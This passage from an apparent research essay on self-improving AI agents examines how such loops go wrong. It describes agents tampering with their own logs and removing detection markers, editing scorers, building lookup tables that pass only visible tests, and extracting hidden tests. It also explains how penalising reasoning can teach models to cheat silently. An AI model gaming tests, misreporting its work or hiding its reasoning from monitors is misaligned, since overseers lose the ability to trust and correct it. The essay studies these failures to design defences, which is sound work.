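The definition also doesn't depend on intent. Wang and colleagues wanted labels that an auditor could decide by comparing the code before and after a change, so an accidental bug that drops a field from the log counts as tampering. So does an edit that breaks an obligation without raising the score. This makes sense for someone who relies on the log, because the log is wrong whether or not the change was deliberate. But 63.1% is therefore not the share of iterations in which the DGM tried to cheat.

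At least some of the DGM's recording problems may have been accidental side effects of useful changes. Many of its improvements changed its tools or the way it handles multiple attempts. Code that logs tool calls tends to sit close to the code that makes them, so an agent that rewrites one will often affect the other.

The audit also doesn't show that the DGM's rise from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench was false. Changing the agent's log doesn't make the benchmark's tests pass, and the better score on Polyglot would be hard to explain if the improvement were mostly a recording error. Still, even if half of the flagged iterations were false alarms, almost a third of all iterations would contain a real integrity problem, which is far too many to trust the agent's logs.

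### Early edits that stayed

The DGM and HyperAgents ran for 80 to 100 iterations. Wang and colleagues traced the ancestors of each system's final best agents and counted the findings they had inherited, which averaged 3.5 in the DGM and 5.2 in HyperAgents. Some came from the first ten iterations and survived the rest of the run. AFlow's final agents averaged only 0.3, but its runs lasted at most 20 iterations.

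This doesn't mean that selection favoured tampering, because a harmless early edit also stays in the code until something removes it. A fair test would compare how long tampering and harmless edits last. A false alarm in an early ancestor also counts again in every best agent descended from it.

If an early edit makes the log unreliable, every descendant that inherits it learns from bad records, and later developers may mistake the faulty code for part of the original design. An audit after the tenth iteration would leave much less to repair than one after the hundredth, because it could stop the fault before dozens of versions depended on it.

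Wang and colleagues couldn't do this analysis for ADAS, because its released records don't contain enough information to link each version to its parent. A parent identifier takes up almost no space, and without one nobody can work out which later agents inherited a fault.

### Moving the recorder and scorer out of reach

In the marker experiment, the agent couldn't see the scoring code but could edit the logging code. The obvious remedy is to put both where the agent can't change them.

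Google gives similar advice to users of AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites a program to raise a score. The user marks the part of the program that AlphaEvolve may change. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends several protections:

- Put the scoring code in a separate file that the model can't see.
- Check that everything outside the editable part is unchanged.
- Test the winning programs on held-out data after the search.
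- Be suspicious of a program that finishes in microseconds, because it has probably stored the answer.

The second check compares the protected code before and after each change, so nobody has to guess which edits might cause trouble. It would have helped with the DGM's markers if the logging code had been outside the editable part.

Secrecy is useful mainly as an addition to this. The research organisation METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that when hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, their main motive seemed to be learning how their scorer worked. Agents may therefore try to find out about a hidden scorer, and it should still be safe if they succeed.

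*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested how well this kind of separation works. Its agents had to improve machine-learning models that assess credit risk, classify images or judge whether a sentence is positive. The agents' working folder contained the script that calculated the score. One protection scored the model with a clean copy kept elsewhere instead. The other blocked access to the test data during training.

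Atinafu and Cohen tried scripted attacks as well as ordinary agents, which they asked only to improve the score:

| Protection | Scripted attack on the scorer | Scripted use of test data | Ordinary runs with a compromised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always worked | Always worked | 50% |
| Clean scorer | Never worked | Always worked | 0% |
| No access to test data | Always worked | Never worked | 50% |
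| Both | Never worked | Never worked | 0% |

The zeros for ordinary agents follow from the design, since editing one copy of a scorer can't affect another. The agents still edited the scorer in about half of the runs, but the edits no longer had any effect. None of the ordinary agents tried to use the test data, though the scripted attacks show that a clean scorer wouldn't have stopped them if they had.

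The 50% figure is probably weak evidence about current agents. The experiment used two small, old models, with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The figure also pools equal numbers of runs from two agent designs, so it could mean that one design always edited the scorer and the other never did.

Locking the scorer increased the median running time by 25% to 31% for ordinary agents. When the agent made no changes, both protections together added only about 2%. Even the larger increase seems reasonable for a loop that would otherwise select false improvements.

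A locked scorer also makes results easier to interpret. *Self-Harness* (2026) keeps the model, the scorer and the test procedure fixed while the harness changes, so readers can attribute a difference in score to the harness. If people correct the scorer during a search, they also need to rescore the archived versions, as they do with old training records.

### Where the boundary should go

Shah and Kathrotia (2026) propose in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* that a harness that can change should never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. They recommend keeping the logs outside the agent's sandbox, the isolated environment where it works, in storage that only allows new entries. A modified agent should also never be able to give itself more access than its parent had.

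Their experiment shows that an agent can improve a lot under these conditions. They evolved a harness for fixing software bugs and did all the grading outside the sandbox. The harness went from solving 2 of 40 held-out tasks to solving 16. They didn't test a version with an editable scorer, so the experiment doesn't measure how much tampering the separation prevented.

The results suggest that written rules are a poor substitute for enforcement in code. One version of the harness contained a rule against finishing with an empty or untested change. On one set of 20 tasks, the agent finished without a proper test six times when the rule was present and three times when it was absent. A harness that enforced the requirement in code reduced this to zero. These numbers are small, but the DGM's instruction not to touch the markers failed in much the same way.

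The recorder should be part of the program that runs the sandbox and carries out commands in it. A logger inside the agent's tools isn't really separate from the agent, which may rewrite those tools, as the DGM did with its editing tool. Atinafu and Cohen's own file logger runs in the same process as the code it watches, and they suggest moving the logging to the sandbox or the operating system so that it covers more.

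The agent can still keep a log for its own use and improve the format. Comparing the two logs would then reveal invented results without any need for a model judge. With the false Django tests, they might look like this:

| Event | Agent's own log | Outside recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Changed the database code | One file changed |
| Test | Six tests passed | No command ran |
| Finish | Change tested and ready | Change submitted |

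The second row would be enough to reject the agent's account. A score for invented tool use could count mismatches like this directly, and removing markers from the agent's log wouldn't change the score.

An outside recorder can show that six tests ran, but not that they were good tests. In the clinic example, the agent ran its new tests, and they passed because they contained the same mistake as the code. The scorer still needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as hidden tests.

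The boundary may also become harder to maintain as these systems develop. Zhang and colleagues kept the DGM's selection process fixed because of the cost of evolving it, but they see letting the agent modify it as a promising next step. That would make the system more flexible but also let the agent influence which of its own changes survive. As a possible safeguard, they suggest keeping a part of the system that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and shut down the rest.

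## Scores and reasoning records kept out of training

An agent that can't modify its scorer can still learn to raise its score without doing the task better, and you can't tell from the score alone. In the earlier example of 100 bug reports, anyone who saw only the test results would have chosen the version that fixed fewer bugs. To notice the problem, they would have needed a second measurement that the loop hadn't been optimizing.

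Hidden tests can provide that measurement, and so can the reasoning an agent writes down as it works. Both become less informative once they influence training, which can happen unintentionally.

### Visible tests and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an agent's score on visible tests can differ from its score on hidden ones. Its 30 programming tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests that it can run any number of times. It never sees the hidden tests, which check the same features in combination.

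For example, the visible database tests check separately that a query can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test asks for all three in one query. The specification already requires this, and a reference program passes both sets of tests. The benchmark then calculates a gap:

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they ran, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on how the outer search chose programs to develop further. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size was only a rough predictor of the gap (R² = 0.21).

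In one run, an agent tasked with building a C compiler wrote a working one of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line lookup table containing the expected output of each visible test program, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected by visible score, so it kept the table and discarded the compiler.

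Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, which seems too broad. They found deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the parts didn't work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Weaker models had larger gaps, which would also happen if the hidden tests were harder.

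In another experiment that supports this reading, they added combination tests to the visible set so that the agent could see what it was getting wrong. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks. Better tests helped where the agent could do the work but lacked feedback. A loop that selects on visible tests will keep the wrong program whether the agent lacks ability or feedback, so the gap is useful even when nobody has cheated.

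Hidden tests can also reveal whole areas that the visible tests don't cover. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It had been developed against a well-known suite of over 900 test programs, all of them valid. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible *SpecBench* tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. In nearly all the failures, it accepted an invalid program, such as one that defines the same variable twice.

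The 83.3% pass rate is probably inflated. Of the 299 hidden tests, 150 came from the suite that guided the compiler's development, so they weren't really hidden. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about 66% of the other 149.

### More search, more false gains

An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, followed the problem over the course of a search. Agents had to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics chip. The visible score was the kernel's speed when run alone, while the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with the new kernel in place. The study counted an agent as reward hacking if its kernel got faster alone but either didn't speed up training or crashed during it.

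The rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100. This is probably because agents find most of the real improvements early, and further searching turns up more and more changes that help only on the visible test.

Two features of the measure probably exaggerate the rise. First, a task can't count as reward hacking until the agent has made some visible gain, and more tasks reach that point as the search goes on, so some of the increase may come from tasks that had no gain of either kind at step 10. Second, a kernel can actually be faster without noticeably speeding up training. If it takes up 1% of training time, making it twice as fast saves only 0.5%.

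The exact level is also uncertain, because the same study gives an overall rate of 73.8% on these tasks and doesn't explain why it is higher than the figure at step 100.

The study also tried asking the agent to review its own search for reward hacking. When a review followed every apparent improvement, the reward-hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernel tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm-design problems. Reviewing after a random 15% of steps lowered the kernel rate to 61.5%, while reviewing after 10% or 20% didn't lower it. There is no obvious reason for 15% to be special, so chance probably explains some of the difference. Given these mixed results, self-review doesn't look like a substitute for a hidden score.

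### Why a finite score leaves something out

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that better scorers can't completely eliminate reward hacking. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that employees neglect the parts of a job that don't affect their pay.

In the model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort between several qualities of its work. The designers value quality i with weight wᵢ, and the scorer rewards it with weight rᵢ. The agent behaves as if its own weights were:

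- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that the scorer measures
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that it doesn't

λ is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the agent's behaviour follows the score, as opposed to what the designers want.

Suppose a coding agent has 100 units of effort to divide between making its code correct and making it readable. Its designers give both qualities a weight of 1, but they score only correctness, also with a weight of 1. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so returns diminish. If λ is 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 for correctness and 0.5 for readability. The best split under those weights is proportional to their squares, or four to one, so the agent spends 80 units on correctness and 20 on readability.

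| | Best split for the designers | Agent's split |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on correctness | 50 | 80 |
| Effort on readability | 50 | 20 |
| Correctness (scored) | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| Readability (not scored) | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Total value | 14.1 | 13.4 |

The score is 26% higher with the agent's split, and the total value is 5% lower. Nothing here requires the agent to cheat.

Wang and Huang separate the claims they regard as proved from the ones they only conjecture:

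| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Unscored qualities never get more effort than they should, and the result is worse than the best possible one | Proved from the model's assumptions |
| As an agent gains tools, the scored share of qualities falls towards zero, unless spending on evaluation keeps pace with the square of the number of tools | Proved from the model's assumptions |
| Above some level of capability, an agent spends effort on making its work harder to evaluate | Conjecture |
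| Beyond that level, a more capable agent may produce worse results | Conjecture |

The claim about tools comes from counting pairs. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality to check, 10 tools give 10 + 45 = 55 qualities and 100 tools give 100 + 4,950 = 5,050. A team that checks five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100 tools.

Wang and Huang also say that reward hacking becomes more severe without limit as coverage shrinks. Their proof relies on the first result, which doesn't establish this claim, and the claim can fail in their own model. With the settings above but 100 equally valued qualities, only one of which is scored, the total value is only 0.5% below the best possible, because a single modest reward pulls little effort away from the other 99. A much larger reward for that quality would reduce the total value more.

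The first result is more solid, but weaker than the word "equilibrium" may suggest. It compares the agent with an ideal one, so it doesn't show that optimisation makes an agent worse than it was before. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the effect it describes would also be smaller if work on one quality improved another. The result is a good reason to expect some gap between the score and the goal, but it doesn't indicate how large the gap will be for a particular agent.

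### A loop in which reward hacking fell

A self-improving agent doesn't have to get worse in this respect. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², which has two loops with a different score for each:

1. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. It sees a visible score for each attempt and chooses one solution to submit.
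2. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's harness. The system keeps the rewrite only if the submitted solutions do better on hidden data.

The research agent therefore never sees the score that determines whether its own code is kept. All versions have the same budget, so none can win just by using more resources. But the outer loop selects agents by this hidden score, which makes it a reward, so an independent check needs tasks that weren't used to compute it.

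Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on GPU kernels, which the search had not used. They used 38 pairs, each made up of a kernel and a type of model to train with it. A pair counted as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster when run alone but, in training, crashed or kept less than half of that speedup.

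| Agent | Reward hacking rate | Pairs out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Version accepted at step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Final version, from step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Agent developed by people over two years | 39% | 15 |

(The numbers of pairs are worked out from the percentages.)

Lower reward hacking never counted toward the grade. Srikanth and colleagues caution that the rates don't identify which rewrites caused the reduction. One possible cause is a sentence that the final version adds to every coding prompt. It tells the model that private data will decide its score and that it should prefer general solutions. If that sentence caused most of the reduction, a developer could have achieved the same effect by adding it by hand.

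The two separate scores are another plausible cause, but the study has no comparison run in which visible scores guided both loops. The rates also come from only one run, and the final version beat the human-built agent by three pairs. Still, the final version matched or beat the human-built agent on all four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, unlike anything in the search. Those results would be hard to explain if the loop had mainly learned to exploit its grade.

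A hidden scoring script had a bug that made every test case crash whenever one failed, and the final version includes a patch the agent added to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired a broken evaluation rather than exploiting it. That seems fair, but a loop that can improve a hidden scorer through its edits can probably also make it worse, so people should review repairs like this one before they take effect.

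### Three readings of the same runs

A hidden test doesn't help much if the agent finds a way to see it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some intermediate submissions, the model included code that revealed details of the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

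The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. From other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of the best existing ones. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

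Discarding suspect runs may look like the neutral choice, but agents are likely to cheat most on tasks that they find hard. Here is an invented example with 50 runs on easy tasks and 50 on hard ones:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Honest successes | 45 | 5 |
| Honest failures | 5 | 15 |
| Cheating | 0 | 30 |

The success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Discarding the cheating runs makes it 50 out of 70, or 71%, mostly because hard tasks then make up less than a third of the runs. In METR's case, discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

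Developers should therefore keep suspect runs and label them. A useful label would give the rule the agent broke, the step where it happened, who or what flagged it, and how certain that judgment was. Anyone with the labeled runs can then calculate all three figures, rerun the affected tasks after closing the loophole, and correct the labels if a better detector becomes available, none of which is possible with only the cleaned data.

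The same applies to training data, as Composer's discarded tool calls showed.

### Written reasoning as a record

METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. A trace without this reasoning contains only what the agent did. The reasoning may also show why, which matters when an action is ambiguous. For example, an agent that opens a test file might be checking the required format or copying the answers.

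In *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), OpenAI had GPT-4o read a more capable model's records from coding tasks and look for reward hacking. GPT-4o was much better at finding it when the records included the model's reasoning than when they showed only its actions and outputs. So a weaker model can usefully monitor a stronger one, at least when the stronger one writes down what it is doing.

The study found that penalising a model when its reasoning reveals a plan to cheat can backfire, because the model may learn to stop mentioning the plan and still carry it out. Suppose an honest attempt scores 0.5 on average, cheating scores 1, and the penalty for reasoning that mentions cheating is also 1. Cheating then scores 0 if the reasoning mentions it and 1 if it doesn't, so the model scores highest by cheating without mentioning it.

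| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.5 |
| Cheat and mention it in the reasoning | 0 |
| Cheat without mentioning it | 1 |

Before the penalty, open and silent cheating earned the same reward, so training gave the agent no incentive to hide its cheating. With the penalty, open cheating earns the least and silent cheating earns the most.

For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, says the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile. It recommends that developers consider how their decisions might affect it. METR says it could still detect misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol partly because OpenAI does not train against the chain of thought.

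Ordinary training may also change the reasoning, even if no scorer reads it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is being deceptive. The paper found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scales then in use. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it costs more to run.

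An agent's innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence than an admission of cheating. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a forum post, points out that a monitor can't find reasoning that never appears in the text. A loop should therefore keep an outside record of actions and a hidden score in addition to the reasoning.

### Graders that read the reasoning by mistake

Companies that intend to keep reasoning out of training have sometimes let it in by accident. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) said that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally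 trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, describes a separate and much smaller error in Opus 4.6's training, which affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been open to scoring, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

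The problem continued in later models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that Anthropic's August 2026 report has a section on reasoning exposed to grading. Webull, a share-trading platform, reports that this exposure affected at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that new controls are meant to bring it below 0.1%. The 2.7% figure is second-hand, so it needs some caution.

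Redwood Research argues that a simple audit would probably have caught the largest error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random samples include none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. For an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, the same audit would find an example only about 1% of the time. For such rare errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a record and checks whether the score changes.

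Both checks are much easier if the log stores the exact text that the scorer received. If the log stores only the agent's trace and the score, a reader can't tell whether the scorer's input included the reasoning. Anthropic's experience suggests that a reader can't tell from a written policy either.

OpenAI found similar errors when it built a system to scan its past training runs for graders that had seen the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the runs. OpenAI concluded that the effect was probably small because the grader's scores were about the same whether or not it could see the reasoning, and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found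 no difference, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The review mostly agrees, and says the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry is about rare statements. If the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected runs and the grader marked it down each time, this would happen in 1.5% × 0.1% of all runs, or 15 in every million. (The review's own figure is ten times higher, which looks like an arithmetic error.) So few cases wouldn't noticeably change an average monitorability score. But in a very large training run they might be enough to teach the model not to mention the goal, and the developers would lose the evidence they most needed.

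This scenario is speculative, and the review puts the chance that training suppressed something of this kind at about 3%. It suggests that two other causes may matter more: penalties on a model's answers can spill over into its reasoning, and a new model can pick up uninformative reasoning from an older model's outputs. Blind graders are a sensible precaution, but they don't guarantee informative reasoning.

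### The cost of leaving a signal unused

If a monitor can find cheating in a model's reasoning that no test detects, keeping reasoning out of the reward means rewarding runs that someone knows are bad. A company whose current model cheats often would be giving up a lot to be able to monitor a later one.

Developers can act on what they find in reasoning records without scoring the reasoning. Suppose an agent exploits the same hole in a test in 100 runs, and admits it in its reasoning in 90 of them. If the developers use the reasoning to drop those 90 runs from training, the other ten still earn a full reward, and training favours cheating without admitting it. If they instead use the 90 runs to find and close the hole, all 100 lose the reward, whether or not the agent admitted the exploit.

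Fixing the flaw in a test that lets an agent cheat is slower, and for some tasks nobody knows how to write a test without such a flaw. It may be better to stop training on those tasks. The choice also depends on how much damage the cheating does. Some extra reward hacking during training is probably acceptable for a coding assistant whose users will check the work anyway. It would be harder to accept in an agent that works unsupervised on important systems, but monitoring also depends most on honest reasoning in such an agent.

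Harness improvers such as Meta-Harness raise a milder version of the problem. The traces they read may include the agent's reasoning, but a separate score determines which harness is kept, so the pressure on the reasoning is weaker than in weight training. An improver could still, for example, add an instruction to reason briefly to save tokens, and the agent would then reveal less. Recording how the reasoning's length and content change between harness versions would help an auditor notice this.

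### How a held-out score becomes a target

A held-out score can influence the agent in the same indirect way, even if no one trains the agent on it. People read the score, fix the problems it reveals, and check again. After enough rounds, they have selected an agent that does well on that score.

In an invented example, a team produces 100 candidate versions of an agent. Of these, 50 are honest, 40 cheat in ways the team's audit detects, and 10 cheat in ways it misses. The team rejects the 40 and keeps the other 60.

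| | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that cheat | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Versions that the audit says cheat | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0 of 60 (0%) |

The audit was worth doing because it cut the share of cheating versions by two thirds. But it gave a better estimate of the true rate before the team acted on it. Afterwards it detects no cheating, because all the cheating that remains is of the kind it can't detect. If the team builds its next versions from these 60 and uses the same audit again, that kind can keep spreading. Something similar happened in a single round of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search, when the version that had removed its detection markers received a perfect score.

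Redwood Research argues that selecting against the reward hacking developers notice may push a model towards the reward hacking they miss. thezvi applies this argument to safety evaluations, since a company that knows what it will measure is likely to manage that measurement. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR might be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

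METR's position is reasonable but uncomfortable, because a well-behaved model would also show less misbehaviour, and the audit alone can't distinguish it from a model that has learned to pass the audit. It would help to know whether developers trained against the audit's findings. If they did, a later fall in misbehaviour is weak evidence, though the evidence is much better if misbehaviour also fell on a new audit with different tasks and a different detector.

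For each use of a held-out score, a log should record the date, the version tested, who saw the result, and what they changed because of it. A score that developers have consulted twice is still fairly independent, but after 50 times it is closer to a slow reward. At that point it makes sense to move its tasks into the visible set and write new ones.

New hidden tests take a lot of work to produce, and they can be wrong, as most of the BFCL items in Mitra and Saluja's audit were. Nobody could write and check a new set for every version in a loop that releases one every five hours. It takes less work to use one hidden set for routine decisions and keep a second sealed for occasional checks, such as before a major release. If scores rise steadily on the routine set but not on the sealed set, the developers have probably started to optimise for the routine set without meaning to.
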